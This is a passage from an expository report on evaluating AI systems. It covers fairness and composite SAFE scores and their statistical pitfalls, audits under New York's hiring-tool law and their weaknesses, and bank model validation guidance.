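The fourth step is misleading when one group is much smaller than the other. The curves reflect each group's share of the total error, so they differ even if the model treats both groups identically. The formulas imply that in a large population split 90 to 10, such a model will have an expected disparity of about (0.9 − 0.1)/2 = 0.40 and therefore an RGF of only about 0.60.

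Damaging the predictions for the minority can raise the fairness score (RGF), because it brings the minority's share of the error closer to the majority's. Atif and Giudici found this in a simulation of 5,000 loan applicants, about 10% of them in a minority group. They trained four kinds of model and then added random noise to the minority's predictions. For logistic regression, the noise raised the minority's average error from 0.052 to 0.110, but RGF rose from 0.59 to 0.72. The other three models also appeared to become fairer.

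Their remedy is a permutation test. The analyst subtracts the gap between the curves that the group sizes alone would produce, then squares and adds up what is left. Next, a computer shuffles the group labels among the applicants at random, keeping the group sizes the same, and recalculates this total. After *B* shuffles, of which *M* give a total at least as large as the real one, the p-value is:

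p = (M + 1) / (B + 1)

A small p-value means that random labelling would rarely produce such a large gap. In the simulation the test gave the right answer every time, with p-values between 0.53 and 0.79 for the untouched models and at most 0.007 for the damaged ones.

Atif and Giudici then used 446,902 mortgage applications from New York State in 2017, of which lenders had turned down about 18%. The larger of the two racial groups made up 90.6% of the applicants. The models predicted whether a lender would reject an application, without using race. All four had an RGF of about 0.66 or 0.67 and a p-value of 0.0005, the smallest that 2,000 shuffles can produce.

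This is strong evidence that the errors followed different patterns in the two groups, but with roughly 134,000 applications in the test set, even a small difference would have been statistically significant. A second analysis, which cut the majority group down to the size of the minority, is a better guide to the size of the difference. A fair model would score close to 1 in this analysis, and the four models scored between 0.79 and 0.83. The random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, had the highest RGF in the full data and the lowest in the balanced data.

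The study also shows how the plain score can mislead someone trying to fix a model. Removing the purpose of the loan raised the random forest's RGF from 0.67 to 0.75, which Atif and Giudici describe as a considerable improvement in fairness. But their corrected statistic, which the test uses and which passed the simulation, rose from 19 to 41, indicating a larger disparity. It also rose for the other three models.

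The test can also miss label bias. A model that perfectly copied a prejudiced lender's past decisions would have no errors to distribute unfairly.

The composite SAFE score combines accuracy, explainability and robustness but, despite its name, leaves out fairness. Giudici and Kolesnikov had earlier found that logistic regression had the best composite score on the same mortgage data. In the fairness study, logistic regression had the largest corrected disparity of the four models, which a bank choosing its model by the composite alone would not have seen.

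### The choice of average

There are many ways to turn three scores into one. The table compares an uneven system, which scores 0.9 for accuracy, 0.9 for explainability and 0.3 for robustness, with an even one that scores 0.72 for each.

| Rule | Formula | Uneven system | Even system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | (a + e + r) / 3 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Geometric mean | (a × e × r)^(1/3) | 0.62 | 0.72 |
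| Quadratic mean | √((a² + e² + r²) / 3) | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Minimum | smallest of a, e, r | 0.30 | 0.72 |

The rules differ in how far a high score on one property can compensate for a low score on another. Under the arithmetic mean, a gain of 0.1 in accuracy always offsets a loss of 0.1 in robustness. The geometric mean penalises low scores more. If the uneven system's robustness fell from 0.3 to 0.2, even perfect accuracy and explainability could not restore its combined score. The minimum allows no compensation. The quadratic mean favours uneven scores, which is hard to justify for a triage model that fails when a nurse mistypes a temperature.

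Weights are another choice. If an assessor counts robustness twice, the uneven system's arithmetic mean falls from 0.70 to 0.60.

Sokolov, Giudici and Kolesnikov (2026) use real loans to show how much these choices matter in *Confidence regions for SAFE AI compliance scores*. They trained two models on 700 records from a well-known German credit dataset, with 20 variables per borrower, and tested them on 300. Their composite score takes values from 21 points on each of three curves, one each for accuracy, explainability and robustness. It applies the chosen mean to all 9,261 possible combinations of one value per curve and averages the results, rather than averaging a single number for each property.

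| Rule | Logistic regression (95% interval) | Random forest (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.631 (0.603–0.661) | 0.672 (0.646–0.700) |
| Geometric mean | 0.535 (0.492–0.567) | 0.601 (0.567–0.632) |
| Quadratic mean | 0.699 (0.678–0.725) | 0.721 (0.701–0.746) |
| TOPSIS | 0.380 (0.357–0.406) | 0.415 (0.394–0.438) |

TOPSIS, a method from decision analysis, scores a model by how close it is to an ideal result and how far it is from the worst one. The random forest did better than logistic regression under all four rules, so a bank choosing between the two could have used any of them. But the choice of rule would matter to a regulator with a pass mark. If the mark were 0.60, logistic regression would clearly pass by the arithmetic mean and clearly fail by the geometric mean.

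The score also depends on the other settings. When Sokolov and colleagues took the geometric mean of single metrics, without the curves, logistic regression scored 0.913 on the same test records. In a separate simulation, they tested robustness with random noise instead of tail swaps, and every composite score rose by more than the width of its uncertainty interval. A provider that can choose the rule, the curves and the disturbance after seeing the results can largely choose the score, so an outsider can rely on it only if somebody fixed all three beforehand.

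### How certain a score is

Even with the rule fixed, a test on 300 borrowers gives only an estimate, because another 300 from the same bank would produce a somewhat different score. The intervals in the table show this uncertainty. Sokolov and colleagues calculate them with a method called the paired bootstrap. A computer draws 300 records at random from the 300 test records, so some appear several times and others not at all. It calculates accuracy, explainability and robustness on that draw, and repeats this 2,000 times. The spread of the results indicates how much the score would vary between samples.

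"Paired" means that all three metrics use the same draw. This matters because they can rise and fall together, for instance if a draw happens to contain many borrowers who are easy to rank. Statisticians measure such joint movement by the covariance. For the arithmetic mean of three metrics:

variance of the score = (1/9) × [sum of the three variances + 2 × (sum of the three covariances)]

Assuming that the metrics are independent means dropping the second term. If the covariances are mostly positive, the resulting interval is too narrow and the score looks more certain than it is. If they are mostly negative, the interval is too wide. In simulations where Sokolov and colleagues knew the true score, their paired 95% intervals contained it between 94.1% and 97.1% of the time. Intervals that assumed independence contained it between 80.2% and 99.8% of the time.

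The practical effect varies. For the German credit scores in the table, assuming independence changes the width of the interval by about 3% at most, which hardly anyone would notice. It is much larger when two models form a chain. Sokolov and colleagues imagine one AI agent that uses the logistic regression and another that uses the random forest. Their scores, this time from single metrics, are 0.913 and 0.906, and the score for the chain is the product:

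0.913 × 0.906 = 0.827

Because the two models were tested on the same borrowers, the errors in their scores tend to go in the same direction, with a correlation of 0.71. The interval for the chain is 0.787 to 0.867 when this correlation is taken into account, and 0.796 to 0.857 if the errors are assumed to be independent.

The system passes if the whole interval lies above the threshold, fails if the whole interval lies below it, and is undecided if the threshold falls inside it. With a threshold of 0.79, the chain passes under the assumption of independence but is undecided once the covariance is included. Most thresholds would give the same verdict either way. An undecided result is useful to a regulator because it shows that more testing is needed. Four times as many test records would roughly halve the interval's width.

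Multiplying the scores is more questionable. It would make sense if each score were the probability that its link succeeds and the links were independent, but a composite of ranking metrics is not a probability. Ten links that each scored 0.913 would have a joint score of about 0.40, and it is unclear how that number would relate to how often the chain goes wrong.

Sokolov and colleagues propose that a score should come with a certificate, as a calibrated laboratory instrument does. The certificate would identify the model, its version and the test data, and record the separate metrics, their covariances, the composite score and its interval. It would also state the type of disturbance and the settings another analyst needs to repeat the calculation. Each certificate would have a digital signature and a deadline for measuring again.

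The worked example comes from a simulation in which one program checks whether an AI agent may take an action and another checks afterwards whether the action matched the permission. The certificate records a score of 0.808, with an interval from 0.768 to 0.847, and expires after ninety days. The system may act if the threshold is 0.75, but must refer the decision upwards if it is 0.80.

Such a record would make a composite score far easier to check. The signature would reveal later tampering, but without an independent signatory this is not yet third-party certification. The interval reflects chance in the choice of test records and in the disturbances, but not the choice of rule, which changed the German credit scores much more. It also assumes that future applicants will resemble those in the test, and a fixed expiry date gives only rough protection against change.

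### Whether strengths can offset weaknesses

Some critics object in principle to compensation between properties. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt, 2026) sets out three conditions that a generative AI system must meet before its users are justified in relying on its output. The system must communicate the limits of its competence, users must be able to inspect and contest its output, and it must not discount what people know because of who they are. The paper calls these conditions "non-fungible", meaning that a system cannot make up for falling below the required level on one by exceeding it on another.

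Karnatak and colleagues give an example from hiring. Wilson and Caliskan tested three language models that match résumés to job descriptions, changing only the names on the résumés. The models favoured names associated with white people in 85% of the comparisons by race. An employer could respond by showing recruiters how the ranking works and letting them challenge it, but Karnatak and colleagues point out that this would make the bias visible without removing it. An applicant ranked at the bottom gains nothing from a good explanation, yet with an arithmetic mean, the explanation would still raise the system's overall score.

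In this form the objection is convincing, but it only rules out trade-offs that push a property below its minimum. Trade-offs above the minimum can be sensible. For example, a hospital might accept slightly less robustness in return for catching many more cases of sepsis. Karnatak and colleagues don't specify the minimums, since they offer no scoring rubric and expect the required levels to depend on context. Their conditions also differ from the SAFE properties, so each SAFE property needs its own argument about what it can be traded for.

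The simplest response is to set a separate threshold for each property and pass only the systems that meet them all. If the thresholds were 0.7 for accuracy and 0.6 for robustness, the uneven system would fail no matter how accurate it was. Separate thresholds also avoid the need to judge whether 0.6 for robustness is better or worse than 0.7 for accuracy, a comparison that taking the minimum of the scores requires.

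The minimum also poses a statistical problem. When Sokolov and colleagues adjusted the test until a model's accuracy and robustness were equal, two standard methods of calculating the minimum's interval gave results that differed by about a quarter. They recommend checking the separate intervals for each property in such cases. Thresholds have drawbacks too, since a system that scores 0.59 fails while one that scores 0.61 passes, and they do not rank the systems that pass. An assessor could apply thresholds first and use a composite score only to compare the systems that pass.

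Another option is to publish the score for each property and let readers weigh them. A common format is the radar chart, in which each property has its own axis and the scores form a polygon. This suits a hospital with an expert committee better than a patient or a job applicant. Mattioli, Sohier and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a holistic approach for AI trustworthiness assessment*, find radar charts useful for comparing two systems, but note that they don't show how the properties interact. With four or more axes, the polygon's area also depends on the order of the axes.

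Mattioli and her co-authors worked on Confiance.ai, a French research programme on AI for safety-critical systems such as aircraft and cars. They describe combining different properties as adding "oranges and apples", and propose to do it with multi-criteria decision analysis, a set of methods for choosing between options that differ in several ways. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Arrange the properties in a tree, with overall trustworthiness at the root and specific attributes as the leaves.
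2. Choose a metric for each leaf.
3. Convert each metric to a scale from 0 to 1 that represents how satisfied the stakeholders would be with a given value.
4. Combine the converted values with a rule that reflects the trade-offs the stakeholders would accept.

The overall score is F(u₁(x₁), …, uₙ(xₙ)), where each *x* is a raw metric, each *u* converts it to satisfaction, and *F* combines the results. For the third step, Mattioli and colleagues recommend MACBETH, an established method for building such scales. Unlike ordinary rescaling, MACBETH can account for the possibility that raising sensitivity from 0.50 to 0.60 may be worthless to a hospital that needs at least 0.80.

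The usual rule for the fourth step is a weighted sum, which assumes that the criteria do not interact. Mattioli and colleagues prefer the Choquet integral, which gives a weight to every combination of criteria as well as to each criterion alone. Suppose a hospital gives accuracy alone a weight of 0.3, robustness alone 0.3, and the two together 1, because neither is of much use without the other. A system with 0.9 for accuracy and 0.3 for robustness scores 1 × 0.3 for the level it reaches on both, plus 0.3 × (0.9 − 0.3) for its extra accuracy, for a total of 0.48. An equally weighted sum would give it 0.60. A system with 0.6 for both accuracy and robustness scores 0.60 under either method.

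This reply deals with compensation most directly, because stakeholders state how much of it they will accept. But they must also supply many weights, six for three criteria and 1,022 for ten. In 2023 the programme had not yet finished its work on this step or shown that the method produces scores on which different assessors would agree.

### A common range and a common unit

The argument for using SAFE as a common scale is that all its metrics have the same meaning. Babaei and Giudici (2025), in *A statistical package for safe artificial intelligence*, describe them as percentages of an ideal of full compliance. The metrics do share a meaning at the top of the scale, where 1 always stands for an ideal. But an assessor who averages them also assumes that a step of 0.1 is worth the same on each.

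A study of bank employees' salary growth in *Correlation Metrics for Safe Artificial Intelligence* gives reason to doubt this. It compares the rank-based metrics with versions built on R², which measures how close predictions come to the actual values. Both equal 1 for a perfect model. For the same regression model and data, accuracy was 0.89 by ranks and 0.40 by R², and robustness was 0.76 by ranks and 0.04 by R². The model ordered employees well but predicted amounts poorly, and its predictions changed a great deal when the data did. Both kinds of figure are legitimate, and putting them on a scale from 0 to 1 doesn't show which should go into an average.

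Rescaling the scores can also reverse a comparison. Squaring a score leaves it between 0 and 1 and keeps all systems in the same order on that property. With the original scores, the even system beats the uneven one by 0.72 to 0.70. If the assessor squares every score first, the uneven system wins by 0.57 to 0.52. To decide which system is better, the assessor needs a reason to prefer one version of the scale.

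The lower parts of the scales do not match either. Guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5, whereas an even-handed model can have an RGF of 0.6 simply because one group is small. A robustness of 0.9 means little unless we know how severe the disturbance was. Mattioli and colleagues say that, strictly speaking, nobody can measure trustworthiness, because measurement compares a physical property with a reference quantity of the same kind, as a ruler does with length. They still think that each attribute can have its own scale.

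Their satisfaction scales come closer to providing a common unit, because 0.6 stands for the same degree of satisfaction on every property. But the unit depends on whose satisfaction is measured. A bank and its rejected applicants would probably draw different scales for the same model. Whether a score would mean the same in a bank as in a hospital is a separate question.

None of these scales measures how much harm a failure does. Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026) make this point about SAFE in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, writing that tools of this kind use the provider's own data to assess how likely harm is, and that assessing its severity requires evidence about what happens to people outside the provider. A model that ranks some patients with sepsis below healthy ones can have the same RGA of 0.9 as a model that misranks borrowers who will miss a single payment.

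## The hiring bias audit: New York's law and its results

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) gives employers much less choice over what to measure than the builder of a composite score has. It prescribes one metric, the impact ratio, and requires an independent auditor to calculate it and the employer to publish it. When enforcement began in July 2023, no other jurisdiction required bias audits of commercial AI systems. Researchers and a state auditor have since examined the results, so the law provides unusually good evidence of what happens when a legislature prescribes a numerical measure of fairness.

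### Who needs an audit

The law applies to employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen job applicants, or employees seeking promotion, for jobs based in the city. The vendors who build most of these tools have no duties under it. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, counts software as such a tool only if its output is the sole factor in a decision, outweighs every other factor, or overrules conclusions reached in another way. An employer that gives equal weight to the software's score and a recruiter's opinion therefore falls outside the law.

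An employer covered by the law may use a tool only if an auditor has examined it in the past year. The auditor cannot have helped build, sell or use the tool, and cannot work for the employer or vendor or have a financial interest in either. The data should come from real use of the tool, and several employers may pool their records. If there are too few records for a "statistically significant" audit, the auditor may use test data instead. The department has not defined that phrase or set a standard for test data, but it forbids auditors from using software to guess applicants' race or sex.

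Before using the tool, the employer must publish the date of the audit and the source of its data. For each group, it must also publish the number of applicants, the rate and the impact ratio. It must state how many applicants the audit left out because their race or sex was unknown. Applicants who live in the city must get ten business days' notice. They may ask for a different selection process, but the employer does not have to provide one. The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

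### The impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

For tools that select applicants or sort them into classes, the formula is:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most selected group

Suppose a tool picks 300 of 1,000 male applicants and 210 of 1,000 female applicants for an interview. The selection rates are 30% and 21%, so the women's impact ratio is 0.21/0.30 = 0.70. The auditor repeats the calculation for seven categories of race and ethnicity and for each combination of those categories with sex, such as Black women.

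Many tools give each applicant a score instead. The auditor then replaces the selection rate with the scoring rate, which is the share of a group that scores above the median of all applicants:

impact ratio = scoring rate of a group / scoring rate of the highest-scoring group

This version can miss a large disparity, because few employers interview half of their applicants. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median, so the published ratio is 1.00. If the employer interviews only the top 20, and 15 of them are men, the selection rates are 15% for men and 5% for women, and the ratio for interviews is 0.33. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) therefore recommends measuring disparities along the whole range of scores.

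The impact ratio comes from federal practice. Under the four-fifths rule, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces US workplace discrimination law, generally treats a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of "adverse impact". The women's ratio of 0.70 is below that threshold, and the tool would have had to pick 240 women to reach 0.80. The four-fifths rule is only a rule of thumb, and the ratio alone cannot prove discrimination or rule it out.

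Local Law 144 uses the same arithmetic but sets no minimum ratio. According to the department's guidance, the law doesn't require any specific action in response to an audit's results, although other laws against discrimination still apply. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.70 has therefore complied, but using a tool that was never audited breaks the law even if the tool would score 1.00.

### What the ratio leaves out

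The impact ratio doesn't show whether a tool selects people who would do the job well. A tool that picked applicants by lottery would have ratios close to 1.00 but would be useless for hiring. A low ratio may also reflect a difference in qualifications between the groups that applied, as the 0.61 in the earlier hiring example did.

The audit also covers only sex, race and ethnicity. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) mentions an EEOC case, settled in 2023, about software that automatically rejected older applicants. Such software could have an impact ratio of 1.00 for every group audited if it rejected older people of every race and both sexes at the same rate. The audit also leaves out disability, so its figures wouldn't show that a blind applicant can't complete a test.

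The tool is often only one step in hiring. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) report from their work as auditors that decisions made before and after the software runs can greatly change the outcome. A model's metrics may show who was ranked highly but not who got an offer. The point is sound, although both work for Eticas.ai and have a commercial interest in it, since the company sells compliance software for this law and a broader auditing product.

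An auditor may leave out the impact ratio of any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, as long as the summary gives a reason and the group's numbers. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino want to end this exemption because it hides the groups that are often most at risk. Native Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders, for example, make up about 0.04% of the city's population, according to census figures, so few employers would have to report a ratio for them.

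In the city's own worked example, only one of the 23 ratios is below 0.80. It is the ratio for Native American women, of whom the tool selected 7 out of 17. An auditor could have omitted it because they were less than 1% of the applicants. But selecting one more of them would have raised the ratio from 0.79 to 0.90, so a ratio based on 17 people is weak evidence about the tool. Combining several years of applicants would help small groups more than abolishing the exemption would.

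Many applicants also decline to state their race or sex, and the auditor has to leave them out. Gerchick and colleagues calculate how much this could matter. If a tool selected *a* of the *n* known members of a group, and *x* applicants did not answer, the group's true selection rate lies somewhere in this range:

a / (n + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (a + x) / (n + x)

Both limits count everyone who did not answer as a member of the group. The lower limit applies if the tool rejected all of them, and the upper limit applies if it selected all of them. In the example with 1,000 women, if another 200 applicants did not state their sex, the women's rate could be anywhere from 17.5% to 34.2%. If the men's rate stays at 30%, the ratio published as 0.70 could be anywhere from 0.58 to 1.14. These assumptions are extreme, but readers cannot work out the range from the published ratio alone.

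### How many employers published anything

Wright and colleagues tested whether job seekers could find the audits. In October and November 2023, they had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each. Through these searches and a follow-up survey, they found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices to applicants from 13. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had published an audit.

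The sample came mainly from companies that had hired recent Cornell graduates, so it provides little information about restaurants or warehouses. It also drew on an earlier search that had found 14 employers with audits, so the share among employers in general may be even lower than 5%.

These figures don't show how many employers broke the law, because outsiders cannot tell why they can't find an employer's audit. The employer may not use such a tool, or may have decided that its tool doesn't count for enough in its decisions to fall under the law. It may also have hidden the report deep in its website, or be ignoring its duties. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their survey, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. Two employers could use identical software and have different duties, depending on how much weight each says it gives the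 score.

The reports that employers did publish looked reassuring, with only 9 of their 386 impact ratios below 0.80. (The paper gives the share above that threshold as 96%, but its counts work out to nearly 98%.) Wright and colleagues suspect that employers withhold bad results. In a companion study, people in the auditing industry said that many of the tools on the market, if not most, score below 0.80, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it.

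Employers with low ratios also have an incentive not to publish them. A full year of daily violations would cost an employer at most $547,500, while publishing a low ratio might provide evidence for a larger lawsuit. The threat from federal agencies has since weakened, because the president ordered them in April 2025 to give low priority to cases based on disparate impact, but applicants can still sue.

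### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues, a team from the American Civil Liberties Union and several universities, spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024. They found 116, in 44 reports from 31 organisations. About 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, had one. At least one impact ratio was below 0.80 in 53% of the audits. All of these low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex combined, not by sex alone.

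This is compatible with the 9 low ratios out of 386, because that figure counts individual ratios and this one counts audits with at least one low ratio. An audit that covers every category has 23 ratios. If about 2% of ratios are low and they are scattered at random, roughly four audits in ten will contain at least one.

Chance alone can produce low ratios, so the 53% does not mean that half of the tools discriminate either. A tool that selects half of every group in the long run will select fewer than 20 of 50 applicants from one group, and so fall below four-fifths of its usual rate, about 6% of the time. With a dozen groups of that size, the chance of at least one low ratio is about 50%. The law also requires each group to be compared with whichever group did best, which makes low ratios even more likely. Chance would be a much less likely explanation for a low ratio in a group of several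 thousand applicants.

The quality of the audits is more worrying. In 54% of them, at least one impact ratio was above 1, which is impossible by definition because each group's selection rate is divided by that of the most selected group. This usually happened because the auditor had left some groups out when choosing the comparison group. Some selection rates also did not match the numbers of applicants in the same table.

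Race or sex was missing for some applicants in 83% of the audits, and for well over half of applicants in several. When Gerchick and colleagues applied their formula, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.80. Under the milder assumption that applicants with missing data resembled the others in race and sex, the figure was 28%.

Some of the strangest results came from test data, which 16% of the reports relied on. One auditor used a random number generator to create applicants' scores, which is close to auditing the lottery described above. In another audit, the test data gave every group the same selection rate. Such figures probably don't show anything about how the tool treats real people.

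Even an audit of real applicants may reveal little about the employer that posts it. Employers can pool their data, so an employer may rely on an audit that includes very little of its own. Different employers sometimes posted identical results without explaining why. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino noticed population breakdowns that made them doubt whether the applicants came from New York. The law does not require the applicants to come from the city or the data to be recent. They propose limiting audits to data from the last twelve months and to hiring relevant to the city. They also point out that auditors depend on data their clients supply, and suggest that regulators rerun a small random sample of audits on the actual systems.

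Some companies nevertheless drew sweeping conclusions from these documents. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", although the public version apparently did not give the number of applicants in each group. One auditor reported that tools had "passed" even when it did not know the race or sex of most applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which this auditor failed a tool.

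### Enforcement

The New York State Comptroller, who audits government agencies, examined how the city had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called the city's system "ineffective". The department mostly waited for complaints, but when state auditors made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, 75% of the calls never reached the department. The department had also found only one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations in the same audits.

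According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, those 32 companies came from lists of employers that had published audits. The review therefore found all these problems among employers that had at least tried to comply, and it did not cover the larger number that had published nothing. The possible violations concerned the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how employers posted the results.

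The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's thirteen recommendations in full and one in part. According to Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells these audits, the department declined to study why so few people complain or to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint. The second refusal matters a good deal because applicants can hardly know that an audit is missing.

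The department has since changed its general approach to enforcement. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm alert from November, describes a more aggressive agency under a new commissioner, Sam Levine, with more money and staff and a new research division. It advises companies to inventory their hiring tools. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that Levine's AI strategy stresses enforcing existing laws. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) also orders a study of how such tools affect employees. More inspections would uncover missing and faulty audits, but a low ratio would still not be a violation.

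### The case for a narrow metric

The impact ratio is still useful. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino call it limited and misleading as a test of fairness, but concede that it works without "true labels", which here means knowledge of who would have done the job well. Employers rarely have this knowledge about the people they reject, but they can easily count applicants and invitations.

It is also easy to check, because anyone with the counts can repeat the division without seeing the vendor's code. Gerchick and colleagues caught the inconsistent selection rates this way, which a reader of a composite score could rarely do. The definition leaves much less room for choosing a flattering formula, even though many auditors misapplied it. Employers and auditors have more freedom in choosing the data, so outsiders should check that choice first.

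The law may also do some good before anyone reads an audit, by making employers measure what their tools do and discuss whether they need them. Wright and colleagues think this is how it is most likely to change the industry. One employer told them that it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York City. It is uncertain whether this helps applicants, because the recruiters who take over may be more biased than the software, and no law requires employers to publish impact ratios for human decisions. Wright and colleagues would require employers to report on the alternative to the software too.

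Most of the failures above come from the rules around the ratio and could be fixed without replacing it. Wright and colleagues would extend the law to any system that reduces applicants to a score or ranking, however much weight the employer says it gives the result. Gerchick and colleagues would make employers register each audit with the city before using a tool, have the city publish all the audits in one place, and require auditors to report the range of ratios possible given the missing data.

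Wright and colleagues also suggest setting a minimum ratio, even an arbitrary one. A low ratio would then have consequences, but a fixed minimum would fail many even-handed tools by chance and give employers another reason to pick convenient data. It would be better to treat a low ratio as a reason to investigate, as the four-fifths rule does, and require the employer to explain it. None of these changes would make the ratio measure whether a tool chooses good employees, which needs separate evidence.

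### Hiring rules elsewhere

Other governments have shown little interest in copying the metric. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) compares New York's law with six other laws and proposals that require an audit or assessment, including the EU's AI Act and a Canadian directive on automated decisions. The others mostly involve broader assessments of risk or of conformity with a list of requirements, and New York's is the only one of the seven written specifically for hiring.

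American states have taken other approaches. California's civil rights regulations, in force since October 2025, apply discrimination law to automated hiring systems and make an employer's testing for bias relevant if an applicant sues, but they do not prescribe a ratio. Colorado's 2024 AI act called for impact assessments of high-risk systems, but the legislature postponed it in 2025 before it took effect. In Illinois, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), amendments in force since January 2026 require employers to give notice of their use of AI and forbid them to use it in a discriminatory way. The amendments do not specify how to measure discrimination, unlike Local Law 144, which prescribes a measurement but leaves the ban on discrimination to other laws.

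## How banks and hospitals validate their models

New York's audits compare how often a hiring tool selects each group, but they do not test whether its scores predict anything. Banks and hospitals were testing predictions long before "trustworthy AI" became a common phrase, because a bank loses money when its default forecasts are wrong, and patients may die when a hospital's predictions are wrong. Both must decide what a model is for, what to measure, who checks the results and what happens when the model fails.

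### What a bank claims for a model

The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued SR 11-7 in April 2011, and it was the main US guidance on banks' models for 15 years. The agencies asked banks to list all their models, to have each model validated by people who had not built it, and to review each one at least once a year.

On 17 April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. The new guidance keeps most of the old ideas but is much less demanding. It is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Management Solutions (2026), a consultancy, found no such threshold in the 2011 text. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin announcing the change, supervisors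 will not criticise a bank for departing from the guidance. They can still act if poor control of models leads a bank to break the law or run itself unsafely.

Under SR 26-2, good development starts with a clear statement of the model's purpose. For example, a credit model's purpose might be to predict a borrower's chance of falling 90 days behind on payments within a year. The bank records the model in an inventory, with enough information to understand its risks. The entry needs to cover the model's use as well as its code, because a model built for car loans may be sound but still dangerous if someone uses it for mortgages.

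The inventory also helps a bank prioritize its validation work. Models that affect large portfolios or serve important purposes deserve the most scrutiny. For a minor model, the bank may only need to monitor its performance and check whether it has become more important. An inventory can also reveal shared weaknesses, such as ten models that depend on the same house price forecast and would all go wrong if that forecast were wrong.

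### Comparing forecasts with outcomes

Validators first examine whether the model's design, assumptions and data make sense. When the theory behind a model is hard to assess, the guidance allows other evidence, such as a comparison with a different model.

They then compare the forecasts with what happened. Suppose a model gives each of 10,000 borrowers a 2% risk of default within a year. It predicts 200 defaults (10,000 × 0.02), but 260 borrowers default.

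observed defaults / expected defaults = 260 / 200 = 1.3

If a credit model starts to underestimate default risk but still ranks borrowers as well as before, its AUC may not change, yet the bank will charge too little interest and set aside too little money. Validators therefore also check calibration, which is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. A calibrated model has a ratio of observed to predicted defaults of 1, but so can a model that overstates the risk of safe borrowers and understates that of risky ones by amounts that cancel out. To detect such errors, validators repeat the comparison within bands of predicted risk.

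The 60 extra defaults are weaker evidence against the model than they would be if borrowers defaulted independently. In that case, the standard deviation would be √(10,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) = 14, and an excess more than four times that would be very unlikely to occur by chance. But a factory closure or a recession hits many borrowers at once, so defaults cluster, which makes a large excess more likely even when the model is right.

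The bank also has to wait a year for the result, and it never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Staff can partly make up for this by monitoring every month whether new applicants still resemble the borrowers in the development data, long before any of them could default. When the model's performance declines, the bank can adjust its output by hand, recalibrate it or build a new one.

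### Who checks a bank's models

The main check on a bank's models takes place inside the bank. SR 26-2 calls it "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by experts who know the subject, are independent enough to be objective and have enough standing to get a model changed. SR 11-7 generally called for validators with no responsibility for developing or using the model. SR 26-2 puts more weight on the rigour of the review than on the reviewers' place in the organisation. That is reasonable in principle, since a separate department can still approve everything it receives. But it makes an outside examiner's job harder, because judging rigour means studying the reviews themselves rather than reading reporting lines off a chart.

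Banks also buy models from vendors that keep their code and data secret. Under the guidance, a bank should still validate such a model, and it can compare the model's forecasts with its own loan losses. Government examiners can inspect all this work, but applicants and researchers usually can't. As a result, the public knows more about the calculations behind New York's hiring audits than about how a typical credit model was validated.

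### Generative AI falls outside the guidance

SR 26-2 covers conventional statistical models and AI models such as a random forest that predicts default. It excludes generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which takes actions, on the grounds that both are new and changing quickly. Banks must decide for themselves how to control these two kinds of AI.

The exclusion leaves out the systems that are hardest to validate. A bank can check a default forecast against whether the borrower defaulted, but a chatbot's advice has no single outcome to compare it with. The chatbot may also give different answers to the same question, and its supplier may update the model without the bank's involvement. According to Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026), the OCC acknowledged that the industry's methods for validating advanced AI are still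 evolving, and it expected that banks may use such AI more for important financial decisions.

Bank examiners now ask about AI in routine inspections, according to a June Reuters report relayed by PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) describes the questions and risk tiers that the umbrella group for state regulators published for its examiners in September. The group's members supervise about 79% of US banks. The federal agencies have also announced a request for information on banks' use of AI.

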